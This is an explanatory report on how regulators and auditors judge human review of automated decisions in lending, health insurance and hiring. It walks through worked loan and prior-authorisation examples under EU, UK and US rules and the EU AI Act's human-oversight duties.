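# Human review of automated decisions in regulated industries: what regulators and auditors expect, and how competent reviewers must be

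## What is human review of automated decisions, and who checks it?

Human review of an automated decision means that a person, the reviewer, examines what software has decided or recommended in a particular case, such as a loan, an insurance claim or a course of treatment. The reviewer can accept the output or change it, which is called an override. Banks, insurers, hospitals and drug makers use such reviews, sometimes by choice and sometimes because a law or a regulator requires it. The software may be a machine-learning system that learned from past cases, or it may follow fixed rules written by people. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, counts both as automated decision-making in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). It defines human oversight as the active involvement of at least one person who monitors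 the system, evaluates its decisions and can intervene.

Adding a human reviewer does not by itself produce better decisions, as the EDPS points out. Regulators and auditors therefore want to know both whether the review happens and whether it works, and a firm needs other people to check the reviewer. Two ordinary cases, one from a bank and one from a health insurer, illustrate this.

### A loan application

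Someone applies to a bank for an unsecured loan. The bank's scoring model gives points for facts from the application and the credit report (time in the current job, existing debts, past payments) and adds up the points. *Scoring and Modeling* (2024), a chapter of the US Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) examination manual whose text dates from 2007, calls the total a "numerical snapshot" of the applicant's estimated risk. The bank picks a cut-off score, lends at or above it and refuses below it. Some banks also have an employee look further at applications that score within a set band.

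The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which oversees national banks in the United States, lists four possible results in *Lending and Loan Portfolio Risk Management* (2026): automatic approval, automatic refusal, a recommendation to approve and a recommendation to decline. Generally, only the recommendations go to a loan officer. Most unsecured applications are approved or refused automatically, which many bank managers prefer because it costs less.

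Suppose the cut-off is 680, the bank sends scores between 660 and 700 to a loan officer, and this applicant scores 672. The file arrives with a recommendation to decline. The loan officer reads the credit report and notices that another lender has left out the limit on the applicant's credit card. According to the FDIC manual, the scoring model may then use the customer's highest past balance in place of the missing limit, which makes the card look nearly full and lowers the score. The loan officer asks for a card statement, sees that the real limit is three times that balance, and approves the loan. The officer needs lending authority to do this, meaning the bank's permission to approve loans of that size and risk. Without it, the file would go to a senior colleague or a committee. Either way, the OCC expects a clear audit trail of the approval.

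This is a human-in-the-loop arrangement, in which a person must act on the output before it takes effect. It covers only the cases that reach the person. The system automatically refuses an applicant with the same missing card limit and a score of 655, and the loan officer never learns of it.

### A request for treatment

Many American health insurers pay for certain treatments only if the doctor requests approval first, which is called prior authorisation. The health policy organisation KFF collected the largest insurers' 2025 figures in *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026). These insurers refused 12% of standard requests in Medicare Advantage, the privately run form of the federal health programme for older and disabled people, and 18% on the federally run marketplace for individual insurance. The median response time was about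 a day.

Suppose a doctor requests a scan of a patient's spine. The insurer's software finds no record of the physiotherapy that the coverage criteria require first, and marks the request for denial. Whether a person then checks the request depends on the insurer and the programme. According to KFF's *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review*, AI systems help insurers make coverage decisions "often without any human involvement in the process". In other cases, a nurse or physician opens the file and may find a record of the physiotherapy in a scanned letter that the software failed to read.

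WISeR, a Medicare pilot, uses the second arrangement. It has run in six states since January 1, 2026, according to the *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions* from CMS, the agency that runs Medicare. Participating companies use technology to screen requests, and licensed clinicians must make the final review of any denial. The law firm Mintz (2025) notes that Medicare pays each company a percentage of the savings from its reviews if it meets targets in areas such as accuracy, processing time and quality of care. The clinician's review therefore takes place within a company that earns more, up to a point, when it denies more requests.

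If the denial stands, the patient or the doctor can appeal to the insurer. In Medicare Advantage, an insurer that upholds its own denial must automatically send the case to an independent reviewer. Patients with marketplace insurance don't get this automatic review.

### Checking a case and checking a model

The loan officer and the clinician both act before the decision takes effect. The EDPS considers oversight most important at this stage, because a person can still prevent the harm. An appeal comes afterwards, and only if somebody brings one. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* reports that patients and doctors appealed 11.5% of denied requests that year, and that insurers then reversed 80.7% of those denials in whole or in part. This reversal rate is not an error rate for all denials, because people with strong cases are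 probably more likely to appeal, and KFF points out in its 2026 analysis that a reversal may only mean that the original request lacked paperwork. Still, at that appeal rate, an insurer that relies on appeals to find its mistakes will not look again at nearly nine denials in ten.

In monitoring, an analyst examines the whole system's output over months rather than deciding individual cases. The analyst might check how many borrowers defaulted at each score, or whether denials are concentrated in one kind of treatment.

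Checking a case is different from checking a model. When the loan officer spots the missing card limit, one applicant gets a fair decision, but the model keeps treating every missing limit the same way. Only someone who examines the model will learn how many applicants this affects. Banks call this examination validation. Someone independent of the model's designers tests whether it ranks applicants as intended, and the bank later compares its predictions with what borrowers did. *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the FDIC issued jointly in April 2026, covers this work and "effective challenge", which is critical analysis of a model by experts with the skill, independence and standing to bring about change.

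A firm needs both checks. Even a sound model gives the wrong answer for many individuals. If it correctly predicts that ten of a hundred applicants with the same score will default, and the bank refuses all hundred, ninety people who would have repaid go without a loan, and validation will find no fault with the model. A reviewer can correct one file after another without learning that the errors have a common cause. Stanford HAI's *Toward Responsible AI in Health Insurance Decision Making* reports that many health insurers do not document the accuracy of their models or test them for bias. At such an insurer, the clinician reviewing a single file may be the only safeguard, and cannot see a pattern of errors across files.

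### What a review is for

People ask for human review for at least three reasons, which they tend to conflate. A reviewer may find errors. Review also makes someone answerable for the decision, and it can give the affected person a hearing, which matters most when that person knows something the software had no field for. The loan officer who asked for the card statement did all three, but a review can easily do one and fail at another.

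In Australia's Robodebt scheme, one of the EDPS's examples, staff were formally responsible for reviewing debt notices, but their review did not find the errors in them. Between 2016 and 2019 the system compared tax records with the income that welfare recipients had reported, and discrepancies often led to debt notices. Staff performance targets rewarded volume, and many staff processed the notices without checking them properly.

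In Poland, an algorithm sorted job seekers into three groups that received different levels of support. On paper, advisers at public employment offices were responsible for the results and could override them. But the EDPS describes heavy workloads, limited training and, in some offices, managers who discouraged or forbade overrides because they feared scrutiny from above. Advisers in those offices could take the blame for bad classifications they had little power to prevent. The EDPS warns against organisations using human reviewers in this way to deflect accountability for their systems.

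A review can also give people a hearing without searching for errors, or do the reverse. Appeals let the people who bring them be heard, but nobody re-examines the other cases. A bank that re-examines a random sample of refused loans every month will find mistakes, perhaps many, without hearing from any applicant. Whether a review is adequate therefore depends on which of these purposes the rule requiring it was meant to serve.

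### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated output despite evidence that it is wrong. *Human Oversight in Automated Decision-Making* (2026), by the law firm DLA Piper, describes how this happens in an office. The recommendation looks objective and statistically sophisticated, and the institution appears to support it. Reviewers can agree with one click but may have to justify disagreement in writing. When they have enough cases to review, they start agreeing routinely, and the automated recommendation in effect decides the case.

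The EDPS similarly concludes that a process is in effect automated if a person accepts an output mainly because a system produced it, even if that person formally makes the decision. Its example is a tool that police in Durham, England, deployed in 2017 to estimate the risk that suspects would reoffend. Officers kept the final decision and frequently followed the tool. Frequent agreement alone is weak evidence of automation bias, because it doesn't distinguish officers who rightly agreed with correct outputs from officers who accepted outputs without thinking. Telling them apart requires knowing which outputs were wrong and how officers responded to them.

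### Who checks the reviewer

At the bank, the loan officer's manager is the first to check the officer's work. The manager sees the queue, sets the targets and signs off the larger loans, and is therefore the best-informed checker. But the manager also has a conflict of interest, because he or she is usually responsible for speed and volume too.

The next check comes from people who do not make loans. Many firms have a compliance or risk function for this. Banks also have a specialised form of it called independent credit risk review, whose staff assess loan quality separately from the officers who granted the loans. Internal audit answers to the board and checks whether managers and risk staff are doing their work properly. In a bank, internal auditors sample loan files and often also audit the credit risk review itself, so the OCC does not want them to carry out that review.

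Auditors call this arrangement the three lines: managers, then risk and compliance, then internal audit. The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), the profession's international body, published an updated version in July 2026 among its *Statements of Position*. *The three lines of defence*, from the Chartered IIA, the institute's British counterpart, explains that internal audit can also give regulators and external auditors assurance that controls are working.

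The external auditor comes from an outside firm and gives an opinion on the bank's accounts, so the auditor's interest is limited to what affects them. Auditors often examine the allowance a bank sets aside for bad loans. If the loan officer's check affects such figures, the auditor may treat it as a review control, which is a check by a person that the bank relies on and an auditor can test. Wrongly refusing a customer leaves little trace in the accounts, so the auditor may have no reason to look for such mistakes.

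The last reviewer is the public authority, which in finance is called the supervisor. OCC examiners assess a sample of loans independently and compare their results with those of the bank's own credit risk review. If they find a problem that the bank's staff missed, they look for the cause. Examiners check models less directly. FDIC examiners test selected parts of the bank's validation of its scoring model, but do not validate the model themselves.

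Most of these people are therefore checking someone else's review, and they depend on what that reviewer wrote down. A name, a date and a reason in the loan file are enough to show that a review took place. To judge whether the review was sound, someone has to work through the case again, as the OCC's examiners do with their sample.

Outsiders have much less information about health insurers. Since March 2026, insurers in several federal programmes have had to publish their denial rates, response times and the share of appealed denials that they reversed. They only have to publish percentages so, as KFF notes, an insurer that reports approving 0% of appeals does not have to reveal whether it received any. The required figures also do not separate denials that software issued from those that a clinician made.

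### How binding the rules are

The rules differ considerably in force, and their names don't reliably show how binding they are. A law binds the firm directly. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, governs decisions made by software alone that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. A bank that breaches it faces fines and claims for compensation.

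Supervisory guidance tells firms what a public authority considers sound practice. The April 2026 guidance on bank models states that it sets no enforceable standards and that supervisors will not criticize a bank merely for departing from it. According to a footnote, the agencies may still act against violations of law, or unsafe or unsound practices, that stem from poor management of model risk. By contrast, the US banking agencies' Interagency Guidelines Establishing Standards for Safety and Soundness, which call for independent and continuing credit review, are not optional despite their name, because the agencies adopted them by regulation to carry out a statute.

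Data protection authorities also publish advice. A checklist on human intervention from the EDPS (2026) recommends more formal and robust oversight where the risk to individuals is high and allows lighter arrangements where it is low. The EDPS wrote it for EU institutions, so private banks do not have to follow it, though DLA Piper suggests they may find it useful.

Auditing standards bind the auditor. In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board sets the standards for audits of listed companies and can discipline audit firms that breach them. The standards affect a bank indirectly, when its auditor asks for proof that the loan officer actually read the file.

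A voluntary framework, such as the Three Lines Model, binds only those who adopt it. The IIA notes that not every organisation has to have an internal audit function. If a firm writes such a framework into its own policies, its internal auditors can hold the firm to it, but outsiders gain no rights from it. Similarly, many American health insurers pledged in 2025 to have medical professionals review denials of prior authorisation made on clinical grounds. A patient whose insurer breaks that pledge has no legal complaint on that ground unless a statute, a programme rule or the insurance contract contains the same duty.

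## When does data protection law count a decision as made by a human?

A bank that lets software refuse a loan must be able to justify this under Article 22 of the GDPR and, in most cases, must let the applicant ask for a person to review the refusal. Neither duty applies if a loan officer makes the decision, although the rest of the GDPR still applies and the EU AI Act may add duties for credit scoring. Firms therefore have a reason to say that their software only supports decisions, and regulators and courts have had to work out when that is true.

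### Article 22 and the word "solely"

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The preamble's example is the automatic refusal of an online credit application. The provision is worded as a right but works as a prohibition, so a firm can breach it even if the person never objects.

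Three exceptions allow a firm to automate the decision: if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the firm must let the person obtain human intervention, put their case and contest the decision. If the decision uses health data or other sensitive data, the firm also needs explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest. The maximum fine is €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

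The GDPR does not define "solely". Under guidelines that the European data protection authorities revised in 2018, a firm cannot avoid Article 22 just by having an employee press a button. Oversight must be more than a token gesture, and the reviewer needs the "authority and competence" to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. If an employee routinely applies automatically generated profiles without any actual influence on the result, the decision still counts as solely automated.

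A reviewer can have authority without competence, or the reverse. The Polish employment advisers whose managers forbade overrides may have understood their cases well, but they had no authority. A new loan officer may be allowed to approve loans up to a certain sum without knowing what the score measures. The authorities apply nearly the same test to the review that a person can request after a decision. An older post by the UK Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) quotes them as requiring "appropriate authority and capability to change the decision".

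*ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019), published on the law blog Data Protection Report, summarises the position the ICO took that year, while the UK was still in the EU. If reviewers routinely agree with the system's outputs and cannot demonstrate that they genuinely assessed them, the law may in effect treat their decisions as solely automated. The second condition matters because reviewers of an accurate system will rightly agree with it most of the time. The ICO also wanted reviewers to be confident that nobody would penalise them for overriding the system.

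### When the score is the decision

SCHUFA, a large German credit bureau, calculates how likely people are to repay and supplies the scores to lenders. After a lender refused a loan because of negative information from SCHUFA, the applicant asked the bureau how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA disclosed the score and outlined its method, but withheld the weights as a trade secret. It also argued that it had made no decision, because lenders choose whom to lend to.

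The Court of Justice of the European Union rejected that argument in December 2023, in case C-634/21. It held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision when the lender "draws strongly" on the score to establish, carry out or end a contract. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score led banks to refuse consumer loans almost every time. The Court of Justice was concerned that counting only the lender's refusal as the decision would leave a gap in protection, because the bureau would fall outside Article 22 and the lender would be unable to explain a score it had not calculated.

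Under the ruling, the bureau's score may still be an automated decision if the bank's refusals follow it closely enough, even when the bank's loan officer has the authority, competence and plenty of time to review it. The Court did not say how closely. A lender that refuses everyone below a cut-off is clearly covered, while one that treats the score as one factor among several, and can produce files showing that its officers departed from it, is probably not. Many lenders presumably fall somewhere in between. If a bank calculates its own score, as in the earlier loan example, both steps take place inside one firm, and the question is again whether the officer's review was meaningful.

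Article 22 may change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law. One of them would let a firm treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. The campaign group European Digital Rights (EDRi) objected in *GDPR position Omnibus* (2026) that the proposal moves Article 22 away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. EDRi later reported in *The Digital Omnibus* that an early compromise draft among the member states no longer included the change.

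None of this is law yet, so the original Article 22 still applies. White reported in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* on October 22, 2026 that the Council, which represents the member states, had agreed its position. Negotiations on a final text could start only once the European Parliament had agreed its own.

### The United Kingdom since February 2026

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D. According to the lawyer Erskine-Fox in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, the new articles took effect on February 5, 2026 and do not apply to earlier decisions.

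Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone judging this must consider how far the decision rests on profiling, which is the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics or behaviour. Article 22B keeps a prohibition for sensitive data, with exceptions, and stops firms from using recognised legitimate interest as the legal basis for automated decisions. Article 22C requires safeguards for every significant, solely automated decision based on personal data, including decisions on sensitive data that Article 22B allows. The firm must inform people about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. Article 22D lets ministers specify, in regulations that Parliament must approve, what does or does not count as meaningful human involvement.

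A British bank can thus use software to refuse ordinary loans without relying on one of the old exceptions, as long as it provides the safeguards. It therefore has less to gain than a German bank from claiming that a person decided. But health data is sensitive data, so a health insurer must either meet the conditions of Article 22B or show that a person was meaningfully involved.

The Act does not define "meaningful", but the ICO does so in draft guidance of March 31, 2026. One chapter, the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), lists five things that a reviewer should do or have (ADM stands for automated decision-making):

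- review the decision at a point where this can actually affect the outcome
- be able to influence the outcome
- be free to change the decision, with the firm's authority to do so
- be "suitably trained and qualified", so as to grasp the system's logic, what its outputs mean and where it may go wrong
- take into account the data and factors behind the decision.

The fourth criterion expands on what the European guidelines call competence. Its standard for what the reviewer must understand is high, since many loan officers could not describe the logic of their bank's scoring model. But it is vague about how a firm would prove that a reviewer meets this standard, and the ICO names no qualification, length of training or test.

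Reviewers should apply the criteria every time they make a decision about a person. The ICO rejects ad hoc spot checks because unchecked decisions have no human involvement. This concerns only how the law classifies each decision, not whether checking a sample can be enough for other purposes. Firms should also record how the reviewer was involved. The ICO uses "should" here for what it expects firms to do to comply, and uses "must" for legal requirements.

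The ICO says the review must take place before the firm applies the decision to the person, while the reviewer can still change it. People who design the system, or who only enter the data, are not meaningfully involved in the decisions that follow. In one of the ICO's examples, a bank's software decides in real time whether to offer customers a higher credit limit. The decision is solely automated because employees look at a case only if the customer challenges the result.

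The ICO distinguishes this involvement from human intervention, the review a person can request after an automated decision. Even a good later review does not turn the original decision into a human one. The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026) sets similar standards for involvement and intervention. The later reviewer should see all the data the system used, plus anything new the person sends in, and the firm must normally respond within a month. If reviewers regularly change decisions, the firm's system may have a problem.

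If a shop decides in advance which payment cards it takes and a machine turns the others away, the ICO considers that a person made the decision. It counts the decision as automated when a system evaluates someone's payment history and behaviour. The EDPS, however, also counted software that follows fixed rules as automated decision-making. Under the ICO's approach, a bank's flat refusal to lend to anyone under 18 would probably fall outside the rules, while a refusal based on a credit score falls within them.

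UK courts may take the SCHUFA ruling into account but are not bound by it, because it came after the UK had left the EU's legal system. The ICO seems to place the decision later in the process than the Court of Justice did. In the ICO's *What is ADM?*, an insurer's risk score is profiling, and the automated decision occurs when the insurer bases a premium on that score without meaningful human involvement. On that view, a competent reviewer at the insurer can still make the decision a human one.

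The guidance is still a draft. The consultation has closed, and the ICO's *Technology* page gives winter 2026 as the date for the final version. The Information Commission took over the ICO's functions, with the same powers, on September 30, 2026, according to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026). On November 13, the Commission still called its guidance on automated decisions "forthcoming" in *AdTech 3.0* (2026). A statutory code of practice is to follow, according to the ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026). Until then, firms have a detailed account of how the regulator interprets the law, which it may still revise.

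### California and Colorado

The United States has no general equivalent of Article 22. California comes closest, with regulations that its privacy agency completed in September 2025 under the California Consumer Privacy Act. They apply when a business uses technology to replace or substantially replace human decision-making in significant decisions, such as those about lending, jobs or healthcare. A business falls outside them if there is human involvement, meaning that a person knows how to interpret and use the technology's output, reviews and analyses that output together with any other relevant information, and has the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

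California's definition is close to the European test but gives less detail on competence. It requires reviewers to know how to use the output, but does not mention training or understanding the system's limitations. Businesses that already use such technology for significant decisions have until January 1, 2027 to comply. They will have to tell people about it beforehand, explain its use on request and generally let them opt out. They do not have to offer the opt-out if they let people appeal to a human reviewer with the power to overturn the decision.

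Much of this does not apply to banks and hospitals because of exemptions in the underlying act. The act does not cover personal information subject to the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, the federal financial privacy law. That includes most of the information a household gives a bank when it applies for a loan. The act also exempts medical information covered by California's confidentiality law and patient data covered by HIPAA, the federal health privacy law. Non-profit organisations, including many American hospitals, are generally outside the act altogether.

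The Californian rules still apply mostly in peripheral cases. The federal financial law protects people who borrow for personal or household purposes, so a sole trader seeking a business loan may be able to rely on the Californian rules. A bank's job applicants and employees may also be able to. The consumer in the earlier loan example generally cannot, even though that consumer's file gives the best evidence of whether a reviewer was paying attention.

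Colorado's right to human review will take effect on January 1, 2027, under Senate Bill 26-189. The law lets people request meaningful human review of an adverse decision, but only to the extent that this is commercially reasonable. In May 2026, the legislature replaced the state's AI Act of 2024 with this bill, having earlier postponed the act to June 30, 2026. The 2024 act would have let people appeal against an adverse decision and have a person review it where technically feasible. The new right resembles the safeguard in Article 22C more than the Californian definition, because the person reviews the decision after the system has made it.

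### What regulators found in practice

The most detailed evidence comes from recruitment. The lawyer Carter (2026) reports that the ICO gathered information from more than 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026 and published the results as *Recruitment rewired*. Most of the employers thought their tools only supported decisions. Hiring managers saw each candidate's score on a dashboard and selected people for the next round by hand, which the employers argued was meaningful human involvement.

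The ICO disagreed, concluding in the chapter *Meaningful human involvement* that employers were in practice using the tools to make solely automated decisions. It often saw evidence that managers were unlikely to look at the scores or answers of low-scoring candidates. Employers also could not consistently show what they had done to prevent overreliance when there were many applications.

In one case study, a tool marks candidates red, amber or green. The manager is trained to review every score, but concentrates on the greens, reads some of the ambers and glances at the reds before rejecting them. The ICO treats the rejections of the red candidates as solely automated. The same manager, using the same tool, therefore makes human decisions about some applicants but not others. The applicants who miss a real review are those the software rated lowest, who have the most to gain from one.

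The inquiry covered a small group of employers and, according to the ICO's *Key findings* chapter, looked at their processes rather than outcomes for candidates, so it cannot show how many of the red candidates deserved a better mark. It led to no fines. National Technology News, in *ICO warns businesses over use of automated hiring tools*, reports that the regulator wrote to 16 organisations it believed were using automated decisions in recruitment, and that they committed to improving their practices. The ICO expects employers either to give every candidate a real review or to accept that the decisions are automated and apply the safeguards.

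Survey figures are more reassuring. In the ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), a draft impact assessment, 84% of organisations that have adopted AI say they check its outputs, 67% report significant checking and only 2% report no oversight. But these figures are self-reported, and the employers in the recruitment inquiry would presumably also have said that they checked the outputs. Much of the surveyed organisations' AI also makes no decisions about people.

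The same caution applies to the number of automated decisions. In 2024, 1% of UK businesses that handle digital personal data, and 10% of large ones, reported using automated decision-making. The ICO points out that many organisations call their systems "decision support" instead, and infers that the true figure is low because people remain involved. Its recruitment inquiry casts doubt on this inference, because most of those employers used much the same description and the ICO thought they were wrong. In finance, 55% of AI applications involved some automated decision-making, and the impact assessment puts fully autonomous uses at 2%. The figures do not show how many of the rest have a reviewer who would meet the five criteria.

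Data protection authorities have fined lenders for failing to explain automated refusals. Hamburg's authority fined a financial company about €492,000 in 2025. The company's software had turned down credit card applications from several customers with good credit standing, and the company did not adequately explain why when they asked. Berlin's authority had fined a bank €300,000 in 2023 over a similar refusal. Neither case depended on whether a reviewer's involvement was meaningful, because software had refused the customers on its own.

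In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on this question in a ride-hailing case. Uber had deactivated the accounts of drivers it suspected of fraud, and said that its employees had reviewed the cases. The court found that the employees' role was little more than symbolic, so it treated the deactivations as automated decisions.

### One refusal, three reviews

The loan applicant from the earlier example scored 672 against a cut-off of 680, partly because another lender had left out the limit on a credit card. Suppose the bank refuses the loan, and its file contains an officer's name, a date and the reason "insufficient credit standing". Three different reviews could have produced that file.

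In the first case, the officer has forty recommended refusals on a screen that shows little besides the score, and confirms them all in ten minutes. The bank can prove that the officer has lending authority and has completed training on the model. This meets the parts of each test that concern the reviewer, but not those that concern the review, because the officer never considered the data behind the score. The refusals are solely automated in the EU and the UK, and lack human involvement under the Californian definition.

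In the second review, the officer reads the credit report, notices the missing limit and asks for a card statement. The corrected score would pass. But the officer also sees that existing repayments take up most of the applicant's modest income, and refuses the application for that reason before the bank sends its answer. This is a human decision under all three sets of rules. That classification would be less certain in the EU if the score had come from a credit bureau and the officer had mainly relied on it.

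In the third review, software sends the refusal within seconds. The applicant complains, and a senior officer then does everything that the officer in the second review did and upholds the refusal. This review comes too late to make the original decision a human one. A bank in the EU therefore needs one of the exceptions in Article 22 for the original refusal. A British bank must provide the safeguards, which include the senior officer's review.

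| Review | EU, Article 22 | UK, draft guidance | California's definition* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officer confirms a batch of refusals by score | Solely automated | Solely automated | No human involvement |
| Officer studies the file, then refuses | Human decision, unless a bureau's score was decisive | Meaningful human involvement | Human involvement |
| Software refuses, officer studies the file after a complaint | Solely automated, with human intervention afterwards | Solely automated, with human intervention afterwards | No human involvement, though the review may serve as an appeal |

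*If the applicant is a sole trader borrowing for a business; data from a household loan is generally exempt.

A reader cannot tell from the bank's file which of the three applies. For that, the file would need to show when the officer opened the credit report, what the officer asked for and which facts led to the refusal. The ICO asks for roughly this when it asks for a record of the person's involvement.

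Suppose the officer in the second review had read the whole credit report and weighed the applicant's income and debts, but overlooked the missing card limit. The refusal would still be a human decision in all three columns. The tests depend on whether the reviewer was able to find an error and made a real attempt to assess the case, so a bank with full records can pass them even if its trained, conscientious officers miss most of the model's mistakes.

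## What does the EU AI Act ask of the people who oversee high-risk systems?

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, classes certain uses of AI as high-risk and requires human oversight of them, however much a person is already involved. By contrast, a bank can avoid Article 22 of the GDPR by having a loan officer make the decision. The Act's oversight duties start to apply on December 2, 2027 at the earliest, so firms are still preparing for them.

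### Which uses are high-risk

A system can qualify as high-risk in two ways. One is by serving a purpose listed in the Act's Annex III. In finance, the list includes evaluating individuals' creditworthiness and setting their credit scores, but not detecting fraud. In insurance, it covers risk assessment and pricing for individuals in life and health insurance, but not car or home insurance. The list also includes triaging emergency patients and public authorities' decisions on who is eligible for benefits and healthcare services.

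The other way AI can be high-risk is under product law, if it is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, and an outside body has to assess that product before sale. These laws include those on medical devices, which cover most software that helps doctors diagnose or treat patients. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives robot-assisted surgery as an example. They do not include medicines law, so software that checks tablets in a drug factory is generally not high-risk.

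Software that marks a scan request for denial, as in the earlier American example, is harder to classify. It would be high-risk in Europe if a public authority, or a company acting for one, used it to decide who is eligible for care. A private insurer's claims software doesn't clearly count as high-risk, because the entry on health insurance lists risk assessment and pricing but not claims.

The Act also covers only software that infers how to produce its outputs. If a bank's staff wrote every rule of its scorecard by hand, the scorecard is probably outside the Act.

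Adding a reviewer does not take a system out of the high-risk category. The Commission's draft guidelines on classification, published in May 2026, offer no exemption for systems with a human in the loop, according to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026). Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act Commission Draft Guidelines High Risk AI Systems* explains that this is because a reviewer cannot change the system's intended purpose or area of use. Hayes Solicitors' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidelines on High-Risk AI* gives the example of a tool that ranks job applications, which stays high-risk even if a manager approves the final hire.

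A system on the list can still fall outside the high-risk category if it does not materially influence decisions, for instance because it only sorts incoming documents. This exception never applies to systems that profile people, as credit scoring systems do by nature.

### Who owes what

The Act divides responsibility for oversight between the provider, which makes the system, and the deployer, which uses it. Under Article 14, the provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The provider builds some safeguards into the software, where technically feasible. It can leave others to the deployer, but must describe them in the instructions for use. For example, a vendor of credit-scoring software might have the software flag missing data on screen and instruct the bank to have an officer check every flagged file.

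Article 26 requires the deployer to follow the provider's instructions and choose the overseers. The overseers must have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support", according to the current wording reproduced in EdLaw's *Obligations of providers and deployers*. A bank that builds its own scoring model is both provider and deployer, so it has both sets of duties.

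The European data protection guidelines also mention competence and authority, but the Act goes further by requiring support, which it does not define. Support presumably includes enough time, access to the relevant information and managers who accept overrides. A deployer that breaches Article 26 can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (or lower, for small and medium-sized firms).

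### What the overseer must be able to do

Article 14 lists five things that the system must enable its overseers to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate. The case of the loan applicant with the missing card limit shows what these five things could mean at a bank.

Overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations, monitor it for anomalies, and interpret its output correctly. The loan officer, for example, would need to know how the model treats a missing card limit. A score of 672 alone gives the officer little to interpret, but a screen showing that card use lowered the score would point to the error.

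The system must also enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias. This is an unusual requirement for a software maker, since the bias is a human tendency and depends partly on workload and targets that the bank sets. A provider can warn about it in the instructions, or design a screen that asks for the officer's own assessment before showing the score. Either might meet the requirement, but a warning takes much less work, and knowing about a bias does not necessarily protect anyone from it.

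The last two abilities are powers to act. Overseers must be able to decide not to use the system in a particular case, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. They must also be able to intervene in its operation or halt it safely, with a stop button or something similar. The loan officer uses the first power by approving the applicant despite the recommendation. If a lender stopped reporting card limits altogether, someone at the bank would need the second, because automatic refusals would continue while staff corrected the files one at a time.

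All five describe what overseers must be able to do, but none sets a detection rate, the share of the system's wrong outputs that they must identify. Even if the provider supplies clear explanations and a working override button, and the deployer assigns trained officers with full authority, the officers might still miss most of the errors. It is unclear whether either firm would then have broken the law. A regulator might argue that such a system cannot be "effectively overseen", as the opening of Article 14 requires (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 14*), but the Act does not explain how to measure effectiveness.

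### Two people for a biometric match

The Act sets a minimum number of reviewers only for remote biometric identification systems, which match someone's face or another physical feature against a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. According to the preamble, one of them can be the system's operator, and automatic logs of the two checks could be a sufficient record.

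The rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it would be disproportionate under EU or national law. This exception is wide, because those fields probably have the most use for remote identification systems. The rule also doesn't cover a bank that compares a customer's face with a passport photo, because the Act does not treat checking that people are who they claim to be as remote identification. Nor does the Act set a minimum number of reviewers for credit scores or diagnoses.

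### Special rules for banks and insurers

EU financial law already regulates how banks and insurers govern themselves. Under the Act, a financial firm that follows those governance rules has also met its Article 26 duty to monitor the system's operation, and it can keep the system's logs with the records that financial law requires. If the firm builds its own system, its existing governance also satisfies the provider's duty to have a quality management system, except for risk management, monitoring after release and the reporting of serious incidents.

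None of this replaces the duty to assign competent overseers, so a bank cannot rely on its governance arrangements alone if its loan officers do not understand the score. The bank's financial supervisor, which already examines how it lends, will normally enforce the Act against it.

Under Article 27, banks that credit-score individuals and insurers that price life and health cover must also assess the effect on fundamental rights before they first use a high-risk system. The same duty applies to public bodies and private providers of public services for most uses listed in Annex III. The assessment must describe how the deployer will carry out the oversight measures in the instructions for use. It must also cover who is likely to be affected, what harm they could suffer and what the deployer will do if that happens, including how people can complain. The deployer must notify the authority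 of the results.

An honest description from the bank in the loan example would show that officers see only scores between 660 and 700. The authority could then ask why nobody reviews applicants who score 655. But Article 27 requires only a description, and a bank can describe its review accurately without testing whether it works. Hospitals do not need this assessment for AI in medical devices, because the article does not cover systems that are high-risk under product law.

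### When the duties start

The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026 for listed uses, such as a bank's credit scoring, and from August 2027 for regulated products, such as a hospital's diagnostic software. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), often called the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved these dates to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028. Its preamble attributes the delay to late technical standards and the slow appointment of national authorities.

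Many existing systems will be exempt for longer. The Act applies to a high-risk system already on the market or in use before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. For systems intended for public authorities, providers and deployers must comply by August 2, 2030, even if the design has not changed. A private bank that puts a scoring model into service in 2027 and leaves its design alone could therefore use it indefinitely without owing the Article 26 duties. The regulation does not settle how much a bank can recalibrate a model before its design has changed significantly.

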